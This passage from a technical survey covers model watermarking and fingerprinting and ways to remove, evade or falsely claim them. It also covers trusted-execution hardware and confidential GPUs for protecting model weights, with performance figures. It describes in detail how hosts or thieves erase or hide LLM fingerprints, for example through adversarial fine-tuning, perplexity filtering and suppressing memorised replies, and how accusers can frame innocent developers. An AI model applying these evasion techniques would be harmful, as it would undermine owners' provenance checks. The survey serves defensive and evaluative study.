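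*DeepEclipse* (Pegoraro, Kumari and colleagues, 2024) rewrites whole layers. It replaces a fully connected layer with weights A with two layers, the first with weights AH and the second with weights H⁻¹, where H is a random matrix. H and H⁻¹ cancel, so the output stays the same, but the owner's secret matrix fits neither layer. In a convolutional layer, it surrounds each filter with zeros. Uchida's filters had 576 weights, arranged as 64 blocks of 3 by 3. The border of zeros makes each block 5 by 5, so each filter has 1,600 weights, too many for a secret matrix with 576 columns.

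A verifier who knows the trick can multiply the two layers back together or cut off the zeros. To counter this, a second version of DeepEclipse merges H⁻¹ into the following layer and puts small random values in the borders, which slightly changes the network's function. This version lowered accuracy by up to about four percentage points across 13 schemes on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. With Uchida's scheme, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.8% and the match with the owner's message from 99.9% to 41.3%, which is no better than chance. To limit the loss of accuracy, Pegoraro and colleagues first look for the marked layers. They found that the frequency components of marked weights fluctuate less than those of unmarked ones, so these marks were less hidden than their designers intended. For a verifier who uses the original weights, they suggest inserting further decoy layers but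 do not measure how well that works.

### A mark spread over every weight

Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues (2022), in *TATTOOED*, respond to removal attacks with a method from mobile telephony, where many phones share one frequency and the base station separates them by code. The owner assigns to each bit bᵢ, written as +1 or −1, a secret random code cᵢ. The code is a list of +1s and −1s with one entry for each weight that carries the mark. The owner adds all the coded bits to the finished model's weights W:

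W_marked = W + γ(b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + …)

γ is a small constant. To read bit i from a suspect model, the owner subtracts the stored unmarked weights, multiplies the difference by cᵢ entry by entry, sums the products and takes the sign. With R weights, the bit's signal adds up to γR, while random changes to the weights partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of R. For a network with 200,000 weights, the signal grows by a factor of 200,000 and the random damage by only about 450. An error-correcting code repairs any bits that are still wrong.

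Pagnotta and colleagues retrained marked networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on as many new pictures as the original training had used, and the mark survived intact. It also survived all four versions of REFIT, a fine-tuning attack that defeats the trigger sets of Adi and Zhang. Reordering the neurons did not help the thief, because the owner can restore the order by matching each neuron to its counterpart in the stored original.

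The TATTOOED watermark outlasts the model's usefulness under pruning, which is what an owner needs. Pruning half of the weights lowered the model's accuracy from 84.3% to 80.7%, and pruning three-quarters lowered it to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The mark was still complete when 99% of the weights were pruned. The best-known claim for TATTOOED, that the mark survives changes to 99% of the weights, is less impressive than it sounds because the model was no longer worth stealing at that point.

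Pagnotta and colleagues did not test TATTOOED against a fresh model trained on the source model's answers. There is no reason to expect the mark in such a model, because its weights are unrelated to the stored ones. They also did not test dummy neurons or split layers, which appeared in later work. The owner must subtract one set of weights from another, so a network altered in these ways would first have to be restored to its original shape. TATTOOED has an advantage here because its owner always has the original for comparison, but DeepEclipse's trials did not include it. Pagnotta and colleagues argue from the theory of the codes that overwriting with a second mark would leave the first one readable, but they did not measure this. Their removal experiments all used small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

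### Fingerprints in language models

Ordinary fine-tuning can erase a fingerprint even when no one is trying to remove it. *CTCC* (2025) reports fine-tuning fingerprinted models on three public instruction datasets of 6,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples. Detection of one fingerprint, HashChain, fell to nearly zero in all three cases.

Merging, a common practice that combines the weights of two models into one, can also weaken a mark. In experiments on a Mistral model in *ForgetMark* (2026), a fingerprint called Chain&Hash faded quickly as the other model's share grew, while one with rare words as triggers partly survived. The paper's own method, which marks a model by making it forget chosen facts, held up well under merging, but continued fine-tuning gradually brought the facts back and weakened the mark.

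An attacker can choose fine-tuning data to remove the watermark. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model first on mismatched data, to break the link between the secret prompts and their replies, and then on clean data, to restore its performance. It can also transfer the erasure to other models without repeating the training.

A thief who offers the model through an API may not need to change the weights to evade a fingerprint. Many fingerprints use garbled strings as triggers, and the thief can screen for these by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. *FPEdit* (2025) reports average perplexities of 26 and 60 for two collections of ordinary instructions, and 15,827 for the triggers of the ProFLingo scheme. FPEdit's own triggers are plain phrases with an average perplexity of 43, so this filter would let them through.

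*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) showed that a host can defeat fingerprints that use plain phrases too. The host has the weights and serves the model to paying users. It knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the owner's secrets. Suppose a secret question should produce the word "heron". A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, from a list of candidates with probabilities. The host can skip the most likely candidate at the start of the reply, so "heron" does not appear there. The word may still turn up later, where an owner who searches the whole reply would find it, so the host also blocks it and similar spellings for the next several steps.

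Avoiding the likeliest candidate in every reply would hurt honest users, since it is usually the right answer. But a model that has memorised a secret reply assigns it an abnormally high probability, so the host can limit the intervention to those cases. Against one fingerprint, this evaded every check and lowered the model's score on ordinary benchmarks by less than 5%. Owners cannot solve this simply by training the fingerprint less firmly, because a weakly memorised reply is more likely to disappear in fine-tuning.

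Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting methods on Llama and Qwen models with roughly one to eight billion weights. They report complete evasion for eight methods and 94% for a ninth. Some of these figures depend on how strictly the owner checks. For FPEdit, one of the eight, evasion fell to about 90% when the owner looked for the secret phrase anywhere in the reply, and the attack then reduced the model's usefulness by up to a tenth. The ninth method plants invented facts about fictional novels. When the owner asked each question in several wordings, about 30% of its fingerprints were still detectable on a Llama model.

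The tenth has no fixed replies. It trains the model to favour certain secret word pairs when it answers questions on one subject, such as health. The model also favoured these pairs on other subjects, so Nasery and colleagues could learn many of them by comparing the model with an unrelated one, and then suppress them. They evaded 65% of the owner's queries while keeping 92% of the model's usefulness. The attack is weaker than the 65% suggests, because each query counted as a detection if an unmarked model would pass it less than 1% of the time. An owner who asked 100 questions would therefore still get about 35 detections, when only one would be expected by chance. The host's remaining option would be to identify the subject and filter out questions about it.

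In all these cases the host hides the fingerprint without erasing it. An owner who later obtained the model file, through a court or a leak, could run it without the filter and find the fingerprint.

Fingerprints that depend on exact replies therefore offer little protection against a host who expects them. SIMPRINT (*From Bits to Beliefs*, 2026) and PROSE (*The Shape of Ownership*, 2026) follow the advice of Nasery and colleagues to use natural questions and avoid word-for-word matching, but both are newer than those attacks. *The Shape of Ownership* does assume that the thief may rework replies before the owner sees them. However, PROSE's templates recur across a subject area, much as the tenth fingerprint's word pairs do. A host with the weights could try to learn the templates in a similar way, by generating thousands of replies and looking for conclusions that share a pattern.

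## What a detected watermark proves about ownership

Removal attacks cause an owner to miss a stolen copy. An ownership test can also wrongly flag a model that an honest developer trained independently, so a match is good evidence only if such models rarely produce one.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose the owner's trigger set has 100 images, each with one of ten labels drawn at random. Nobody trained an innocent model on these images, so each of its answers should match the owner's label about one time in ten. If the matches are also independent of one another, the probability of at least k matches is

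P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(100, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = 100

where C(100, j) is the number of ways to pick j of the 100 triggers.

| Matches out of 100 | Probability for an innocent model |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 55% |
| 15 or more | 7% |
| 20 or more | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 25 or more | about 1 in 76,000 |
| 30 or more | about 1 in 41 million |

*Cert-LAS* (2026), a watermarking scheme for image generators, allows one false alarm in a million. That rate would set the threshold in this example at 28 matches, and a thief would have to destroy nearly three-quarters of the mark to get below it. *DeepTracer* (2025) applies the same formula to 2,000 triggers, ten classes and a threshold of 20%, and the probability of an accidental match is then below 1 in 10³⁸.

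These figures measure how often innocent models match, so they don't give the probability that a particular matching model is innocent. An owner who checks 1,000 honest services with a threshold of 20 matches should expect to falsely accuse about two. A judge would therefore want to know how many models the owner tested before finding this one.

### Why the chance rate has to be measured

The formula fails if a model's matches on different triggers are correlated. Suppose the owner labels 100 speckled pictures "frog", and one innocent model in ten calls every speckled picture a frog while the others never do. The average match rate is still 10%, but the probability that an innocent model matches all 100 triggers is one in ten, not the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that the formula gives.

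Lukas and colleagues found no method for setting thresholds in the papers they surveyed, so they derived their own thresholds from unmarked models. For each scheme, they generated 100 random keys, each with 100 triggers or message bits, and tested them on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They fitted a normal curve to the match rates and set the threshold at the level that 5% of unmarked models would exceed. The table compares some of their thresholds with those that independent guessing would give at the same 5% false-positive rate.

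| Scheme | CIFAR-10, guessing | CIFAR-10, measured | ImageNet, guessing | ImageNet, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi's abstract images | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Zhang's noise triggers | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| Zhang's content triggers | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Blackmarks | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Uchida's weights | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The guessing formula predicts the thresholds well for Adi's images, whose labels are random, and for Uchida's message, which the owner reads with a random matrix. It fails badly for the noise triggers. On CIFAR-10, an unmarked model would need 49 matches out of 100 to reach the measured threshold, and the formula puts the probability of that at about 5 × 10⁻²². These triggers were cat pictures with added noise, labeled "dog". At the strongest setting the noise nearly hid the picture, so an unmarked model probably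 classified many of them the same way, sometimes as "dog". The content triggers were cat pictures with a white square in one corner. Most unmarked models presumably still classified them as cats, which would explain why they matched less often than the formula predicts.

Unrelated models match a Blackmarks watermark by chance at a higher rate because each answer yields only one bit. Blackmarks also uses adversarial examples as triggers, and these often fool models other than the one they were made for. Frontier Stitching trains the source model to label adversarial examples correctly. An innocent developer who trains a model to resist such examples, as is common for security, therefore makes it look more like a copy.

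A 5% false-alarm rate is low enough for comparing watermarking schemes but too high for accusing someone of copying a model. Raising the detection threshold would protect innocent developers, but it would also make the removal attacks in the previous section easier. Those attacks already got below the lenient thresholds, and they would have to weaken the watermark less to get below a higher one.

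Repeated tests on the same models add little evidence that false alarms are rare. *SHield* (2026), a watermark for models of moving three-dimensional scenes, produced no false alarms in 1,600 trials. If the trials had been independent, the false-alarm rate would very probably be below 0.19%. But they came from only 80 models of 16 scenes. Counting each model as one trial raises that upper bound to 3.68% of models, and counting each scene as one raises it to 17.07% of scenes.

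### How a dishonest accuser can frame a developer

This section has so far assumed that the owner is honest. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that a dishonest owner can prepare triggers for which many independent models will give the recorded answers. They assumed a careful judge who checks that the accuser's own model gives the recorded answers, that the suspect model gives enough of them, that the evidence agrees with a sealed record, and that this record is older than any made by the suspect model's developer. The accuser must therefore prepare the evidence before the suspect model exists.

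The accuser works in three steps:

1. Collect data like the data that other developers will use, and train a model to present as the "source". Train several more models to practise on.
2. Take ordinary pictures and change their pixels slightly until all these models answer wrongly. Record the wrong answers as the secret labels.
3. Seal and timestamp the model, pictures and labels, then wait for someone to release a model for the same task.

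In step 2 the accuser looks for a changed picture x̂ that maximises

L(F_A(x̂), y) + average of L(F(x̂), y) over the practice models F

where F_A is the accuser's model, y is the correct label and L measures how wrong an answer is. Pictures that fool all the practice models tend to fool new models too. For schemes that require a particular wrong label, the accuser instead minimises the same sum with that label in place of y.

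Liu and colleagues reviewed 16 schemes and attacked six. Four of the six were watermarks. Adi's, the entangled watermark and DAWN have already been described, and the fourth, by Li and colleagues, uses a secret encoder to make triggers that look like ordinary pictures. The other two were fingerprints in Boenisch's sense, which rely on features that an unmodified model already has. One, by Lukas and colleagues, uses adversarial examples, and the other, dataset inference, looks for signs that the suspect model learned from the owner's training data.

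The targets included Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that detects features of faces and that the researchers could only query. In the table, the first number is the percentage of 100 false triggers that the innocent model matched. The second is the judge's threshold, set at the average match rate of independent and stolen models. The accuser's model differed from the target in architecture and training data.

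| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | Ten ImageNet classes | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 94.3 against 29.0 | 72.6 against 23.5 | 68.4 against 42.4 |
| Entangled watermark | 69.3 against 32.9 | 87.6 against 37.5 | 68.0 against 2.9 |
| Li | 94.3 against 61.5 | 72.6 against 65.0 | 68.4 against 55.5 |
| DAWN | 69.3 against 38.5 | 87.6 against 42.5 | 68.0 against 26.0 |
| Lukas fingerprint | 94.3 against 57.5 | 72.6 against 30.0 | 68.4 against 28.5 |

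Every false claim succeeded, including those based on dataset inference, which uses a different score. Most claims still succeeded under a stricter threshold, set at the lowest match rate found among stolen copies. The exceptions were Li's scheme on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where this threshold was 100%, and DAWN in one CIFAR-10 test, where the match was 69.3% and the threshold 76.0%. But a threshold of 100% would clear any thief whose copy missed even one trigger.

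The attack takes little computing time. For CIFAR-10, it took 18 minutes on one graphics processor for each of ten practice models, and about 14 minutes to make the pictures. The accuser's model can also be less accurate than the target. One with 75.0% accuracy was enough to claim ownership of a model with 86.3%.

The result for Adi's scheme depends on whether the judge requires triggers to be abstract images, as Adi's are. The false triggers appear to have been altered photographs, the same set used against Li's scheme and the Lukas fingerprint, so a judge with that requirement would have rejected them. The accuser also needs data similar to the target model's training data, so developers who train on rare or private data are safer.

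Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, extended the attack to fingerprints that compare two models' outputs on a set of test pictures. The accuser picks unusually easy pictures that all good models classify correctly and confidently, so independent models look alike. This worked clearly against one method, ModelDiff. On photographs of dogs, the measured distance to an innocent model fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. They propose fixing a target signature beforehand and testing whether the suspect model's outputs match it, which leaves the accuser less freedom. This stopped all the false claims they tried.

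### Who should make the triggers

The false claims succeed because the accuser chooses the triggers. A judge could demand cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the published procedure, but with a watermark such as Adi's, the procedure starts by letting the accuser choose any pictures, and the proof can't show that the accuser chose them honestly.

Liu and colleagues think it is more effective for the judge to train several independent models and reject any trigger set that flags them all as stolen. An accuser could get around this by filing repeated claims to learn how the judge's models behave, so the judge would have to limit claims or charge for them.

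The judge could also generate the triggers. For a watermark, every owner would then have to involve the judge before releasing a model, even though few models end up in a dispute. A fingerprint needs no change to the model, so the judge can wait until a dispute arises to generate the triggers. The judge can't generate them for DAWN, because DAWN's triggers come from customers' queries. Customers could sign their queries to stop the owner from altering them later, but an owner could still conspire with a customer.

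Developers can protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the match with false triggers from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. The 32.5% match is still above the 29.0% threshold for Adi's scheme, so the developer would lose unless the judge raised the threshold.

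### Two marks in one model

A thief who can't remove the owner's watermark may add another and claim to be the owner. Both marks are then present, and detecting them doesn't show whose came first. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking each side for an unmarked original and a version with only its own mark. The owner has both, but the thief started from the marked model, so any "original" the thief produces, even one computed backwards from the stolen copy, should still contain the owner's mark. The test fails if the thief removes that mark first.

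*ComMark* (2025) tested a case in which a thief copies a model by querying it. The thief used 20% of the query data to put their own watermark in the copy and the other 80% to train it on the source model's answers. Only the owner's watermark survived. But a thief could instead add a watermark after copying the model, which this test doesn't address.

Some false claims don't require changing the model. With Uchida's scheme, anyone who has the weights can draw a random secret matrix, use it to read a message from the weights, and flip the signs in every row that gives the wrong bit. Reading the weights with the altered matrix then gives the claimant's name, even though nobody marked the model. *From Bits to Beliefs* describes the same problem for SIMPRINT, in which a language model answers questions with two possible answers and a secret key determines which answer means 0 and which means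 1. A claimant who chooses the key after seeing the answers can produce any signature. For a key fixed beforehand, the probability that an unrelated model yields the owner's signature is about 2 × 10⁻³³, again assuming independent and random answers.

The remedy is a timestamped commitment. Before releasing the model, the owner computes

c = H(w ‖ κ ‖ s)

where w is the signature, κ the secret key, s a random number, and H a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that in practice no other data will produce. The owner deposits c with a timestamping service. The code reveals nothing useful about the key, but in a dispute the owner can disclose w, κ and s, and anyone can recompute c and check its date.

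Shao and colleagues describe a registry in which a trusted third party holds the model and its fingerprint, tests suspect models, and rejects the later of two competing claims. The owner has to trust this party with the weights. A commitment avoids that, but it only proves that someone had a key by a certain date. If the owner has not registered, a thief can do so first. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp in 2023. Without a timestamp, the accuser can make triggers by querying the suspect model directly, which is much easier than preparing them in advance.

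### A suspect, access and a forum

A watermark can't help until the owner has found a suspect model and can query it or read its weights. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, designed a watermark for owners who can only query, and put it in the API's software instead of the model. A separate branch of the software checks each query for a code that only the owner can compute, and adds ownership information to the reply if it finds one. Outsiders can't forge the code, and the model's ordinary answers don't change. The owner could use this watermark to catch an app developer who resells access to the service under another name, but not a thief who copies the weights, because the weights don't contain it.

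A match also shows only that the suspect model derives from the marked one. The suspect model's developer may have a licence, or may have bought the marked model in good faith from the thief. Deciding whether either is true requires contracts, records and a forum that will hear the case. Shao and colleagues note that the law has no mature provisions for the independent verifier their registry needs.

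Standards bodies have begun to address how to test watermarks. In June, IEEE (2026) published standard 3309-2026. It adopts a specification from MPAI, a non-profit that writes standards for data coding. In the current version of that specification, *Neural Network Traceability* (MPAI, 2025), testers mark each of M networks with D different messages, which gives M × (D + 1) networks including the unmarked originals. They then alter the networks, for example by fine-tuning them, distilling them or adding two to four more watermarks, and count missed marks and false alarms.

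MPAI's reported figure understates the false-alarm rate because it divides the number of false alarms by all M × (D + 1) networks, although only the M unmarked ones can produce any. With nine messages (D = 9), a detector that flagged every unmarked network would have a reported rate of only 10%. The specification also assumes that a method's performance doesn't depend on the secret key, so it doesn't cover an accuser who chooses the key dishonestly. It addresses how to measure watermarking methods but not how to decide ownership.

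No court or regulator appears to have published a decision on whether a model watermark proves ownership. The closest case is from China, where the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled on 31 March 2025 that the maker of the B612 app had violated the rights of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, in a model that transforms images. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court protected the model under unfair-competition law rather than copyright. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) reports that the protection covers the model's structure and parameters. In September 2025 China's Supreme People's Court included a case on model weights in a list meant to guide other courts, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. An owner in China therefore has a legal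 basis for a claim, but a court would still have to decide how strongly a watermark supports it.

The watermarks in Getty Images' British case against Stability AI were visible marks on pictures, not watermarks in a model. Pearl Cohen's *UK's First Court Decision on Copyright Works in AI Models* explains that the court found trademark infringement because some generated pictures reproduced the Getty and iStock marks.

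## Running a whole model in trusted hardware: how it works and what it costs

A watermark can only reveal a theft afterwards, whereas a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent it. Putting the whole model and the software that runs it inside the TEE gives the most complete protection.

### One deployment from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to run a language model on a rented server but does not trust the cloud provider with the weights. The company keeps a key server on its own premises, and the deployment goes as follows:

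1. The company encrypts the weights with a secret key, leaves the key on its key server and uploads the encrypted file. The encryption adds a tag that exposes any later change to the file.
2. The provider starts the enclave, which at this point holds the program that will run the model but no secrets. As the program loads, the processor computes a hash of its code and settings. This hash is the measurement, and changing a single byte of the program would change it.
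3. The key server sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave generates a public key and a matching private key, and the processor signs an attestation containing the measurement, the random number and the public key.
4. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor with current security fixes, that the measurement matches the program the company approved, and that the random number is the one it just sent. The last check rules out a recording of an older attestation.
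5. The key server encrypts the model key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
6. The enclave recovers the model key, checks the tag and decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.
7. Customers send encrypted questions to the enclave and receive encrypted answers. The weights stay inside.

The attestation has to include the public key. Otherwise the provider could pass on a genuine attestation with its own public key and receive the model key.

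Gramine, an open-source layer that runs ordinary programs inside SGX, handles most of the encryption and attestation for the developer. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) used it in *Confidential LLM Inference*. The developer fills in a short file that lists the size of the enclave, the program to run, the trusted files and where to fetch the decryption keys.

An attestation identifies the program that started but does not show that the program is safe. If the approved program has a bug that lets a carefully written question read out its memory, the attestation will still be valid. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary attestation certifies the software on a device but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards.

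### What the owner still has to trust

With this arrangement, the company no longer has to trust the provider's staff, the machine's operating system, or the hypervisor, the software that divides the machine among customers. It does have to trust the chip's manufacturer to have designed the isolation correctly and to keep its signing keys secret. It also has to trust its own key server and all the code inside the TEE.

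Outsiders can check only part of the design of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs because NVIDIA keeps most of the system closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) therefore reconstructs the design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages.

The designs also leave some attacks out of scope. Gu and colleagues list two for confidential GPUs. An operator can switch the machine off at any time, since a TEE protects secrecy and integrity but not availability, and a well-equipped attacker might open the chip package and probe its internal wiring. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) note in *Slalom* that SGX explicitly does not address a large class of side channels, which leak information through timing or memory access patterns. A later section covers successful attacks of this kind. The model's answers also leave the TEE by design, so anyone allowed to query the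 model can still train a copy on them.

### Early SGX and the fifty-fold slowdown

Intel's SGX protects a single program by running it in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor keeps encrypted. The processor decrypts each piece of data only as it enters the chip. Early versions suited small programs that handled passwords or keys, but they were poorly suited to neural networks in several ways.

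Memory was the tightest limit. The processors that Tramèr and Boneh describe reserved 128 MB for enclaves, while the weights of VGG16, a standard image classifier, take up about 550 MB. When an enclave needed more memory than was reserved, the system had to encrypt some of its memory pages and move them to ordinary memory, then bring other pages in, decrypt them and check them for tampering. VGG16 uses all its weights for every image, so the system had to process more than 400 MB this way each time.

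Leaving the enclave also slowed programs down. A program inside SGX cannot read a file or use the network by itself. It has to leave the enclave, call the operating system and return, and each time the processor saves the enclave's state and clears its caches. Enclaves could not create threads either. Tramèr and Boneh ran several copies of a classifier in parallel on a four-core processor. Without SGX, this gave almost four times the speed. With SGX, it gave no speed-up for VGG16 and less than 1.5 times the speed for MobileNet, a much smaller classifier.

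The last limit was that SGX covers only the CPU, whereas most neural networks run on GPUs. The best-known figure for the slowdown from running a whole model in an enclave, up to 50 times, comes from comparing the two. Papers on model protection often repeat this figure. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), for example, cites *Slalom* for it. In the *Slalom* experiment, a single-threaded enclave on an Intel Core i7-6700 desktop processor ran MobileNet on 16 images per second, while an unprotected NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU processed 900, or 56 times as many.

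So the comparison changed the processor as well as the protection. MobileNet's 4.2 million weights take about 17 MB and fit easily into 128 MB, so paging cannot explain much of the gap. Most of it probably comes from comparing one thread of a desktop CPU with a high-end GPU. The figure is a fair guide for an owner who would otherwise use an unprotected GPU, but it greatly overstates how much SGX slows a model on the same CPU.

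Later tests of the same kind gave similar results. *No Privacy Left Outside* measured three image classifiers in SGX at 1.55 to 7.67 inferences per second, compared with 103 to 495 on an unprotected GPU. The enclave speeds were 37 to 76 times slower and well below the 30 inferences per second that the paper uses as the minimum for real-time use. *Amulet* (2025) found that running a model entirely in an enclave took eight to nine times as long as its own method, which was itself 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than an unprotected GPU. Together, these figures imply that the enclave was very roughly 20 to 40 times slower than the GPU. One test model, a Transformer, did not fit in the enclave.

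Careful programming recovered some of the lost speed. According to *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), a system called Occlumency, which loads weights into the enclave only when a layer needs them, ran 3.6 times faster than a plain enclave.

### Current SGX on a language model

Newer server processors allow far larger enclaves. Chrapek and colleagues ran the language model Llama2 7B entirely inside SGX on a 32-core Intel Xeon Gold 6530. At two bytes per weight, the model's seven billion weights take about 14 GB, over a hundred times the old limit. With prompts of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs of 128 tokens, performance was 4.8% to 6.2% lower than on the same processor without SGX.

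The 50-fold figure lacks this comparison, although the model, the processor and the software have all changed since 2018. Recent Xeons include a unit for multiplying matrices, which makes language models run much faster on CPUs. The researchers also gave the enclave as much protected memory as the machine allowed. Intel supplied hardware and part of the funding for the study.

Overhead stays low only while the model runs on one processor. Large servers often have two, each with its own memory, and SGX presents all of this memory to the program as a single block. The program may then run on one processor while its data sits in the other's memory, and have to fetch that data over an encrypted link. With two processors, SGX's overhead rose to as much as 230%.

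### Arm TrustZone on phones and small devices

Phones mostly use Arm processors, whose TEE is called TrustZone. It divides the whole device into a Normal World, which runs the operating system and apps, and a Secure World, which runs a small amount of sensitive software, such as the code that protects cryptographic keys. The hardware blocks the Normal World from the Secure World's memory and lets it call Secure World functions only through controlled entry points.

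SGX can create a separate enclave for each program, but on a TrustZone device all trusted programs usually share one Secure World. A bug in one company's model software could therefore expose the keys stored there. Device makers have good reason to keep the Secure World small and restrict who can install code in it, so ordinary app developers usually cannot put a model there.

Memory is again the main obstacle. Kiri and colleagues work with microcontrollers, the cheap chips in sensors and appliances, whose Secure World has only tens of kilobytes of memory. Even compact networks need orders of magnitude more. Phones have more memory, but far less than a large language model would need. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (2024) reports that just building the image classifier ResNet-18 inside the TEE took 1,036 seconds (about 17 minutes) before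 optimisation and 3 seconds after.

Kiri and colleagues avoid the memory limit by leaving the model and its software in ordinary memory, in a compartment that the Secure World shields from the rest of the device. A bug in the model's software then cannot spread to the Secure World. On a development board, this added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference, or 0.07%. The owner can also limit how many inferences a customer may run, which makes it harder to copy the model through its answers. Kiri and colleagues leave the owner to decide how low the limit must be.

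### Confidential virtual machines

Cloud providers mostly rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine instead of one program. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that is not available to the hypervisor. Existing software runs inside without changes, and the program no longer has to leave an enclave to use its operating system.

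This convenience requires the owner to trust more code. A flaw in the virtual machine's operating system, or in any service running on it, can expose the weights, whereas an SGX enclave contains only the program and a thin layer beneath it. The owner also has to do some of the work that Gramine does automatically, such as encrypting the disk.

Chrapek and colleagues tested TDX on the same Xeon with the same model and found an overhead of 5.5% to 10.7% compared with the bare machine. An unprotected virtual machine had an overhead of 1.8% to 5.4%. Compared with that virtual machine, TDX added 3.0% to 7.0%, about as much as SGX adds to a bare machine. The 3.0% to 7.0% figure is the relevant one for a company that would rent a virtual machine anyway. Overheads were 3.1% to 13.1% for four other language models of similar size and the newer Llama3 8B. Chrapek and colleagues did not measure AMD's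 version on its own, but they cite earlier benchmarks in which its overheads were close to Intel's.

Much of the overhead arises because the processor reads the weights from memory for every token, and TDX decrypts them on the way. When the server handles requests in a batch, each read of the weights serves the whole batch. On a larger Xeon, with each weight stored in one byte, the overhead was 9% to 11% for small batches and 6% or less for batches of 64.

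As with SGX, using two processors raised TDX's overhead, in this case to between 12% and 24%, partly because its software did not follow instructions about where to place data. Llama2 70B was too large for one processor's memory, and on two it missed the target of 200 milliseconds per token that Chrapek and colleagues had set to match human reading speed. A GPU is the realistic choice for models of that size.

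### How the protection extends to a GPU

NVIDIA's first confidential GPU was the H100, part of the Hopper generation. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), the host machine must support TDX or SEV-SNP so that a confidential virtual machine holds the weights until they move to the GPU.

Gu and colleagues traced how the processor and the GPU are joined. Each GPU contains a secret key that NVIDIA burned into it during manufacture, and it starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Software in the virtual machine requests an attestation report from the GPU and verifies the report's signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to NVIDIA. It checks with an NVIDIA service that none of the certificates has been revoked, then compares the report's measurements of firmware and settings with the values NVIDIA publishes. If every check passes, the user can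 enable the GPU for use. An owner's key server should therefore request evidence about both the processor and the GPU before it releases the model key.

The weights still have to cross the PCIe connection between the CPU and the GPU, where the host could intercept them. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights and puts them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. A hardware firewall keeps the host out of that region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read the whole register space of an H100 in confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. The other 1,042 returned nonzero values, and NVIDIA has not documented what all of them do.

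On the H100, the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, behind the firewall. Sources disagree about whether the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts this memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that it does. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Blackwell only controls access to the memory, because decrypting the weights at every use would slow the GPU too much. The difference matters mainly for attackers who can physically probe the memory chips, and the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe excludes them. On both generations, the firewall protects the weights against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator.

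### What confidential GPUs cost

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the overhead of running language models on confidential GPUs, with results ranging from under 1% to almost 40%. Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 with an AMD host from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented an H100 with an Intel host from Google. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used a server with eight Blackwell B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low overheads, but they also report unfavourable results.

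| Hardware | Model | Load | Performance lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, one Xeon Gold 6530 | Llama2 7B | batches of 1 and 6 | 4.8–6.2% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| TDX, one Xeon Gold 6530 | Llama2 7B | batches of 1 and 6 | 5.5–10.7% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100, AMD host | Llama2 7B | range of batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100, TDX host | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
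| One H100, TDX host | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests at once | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

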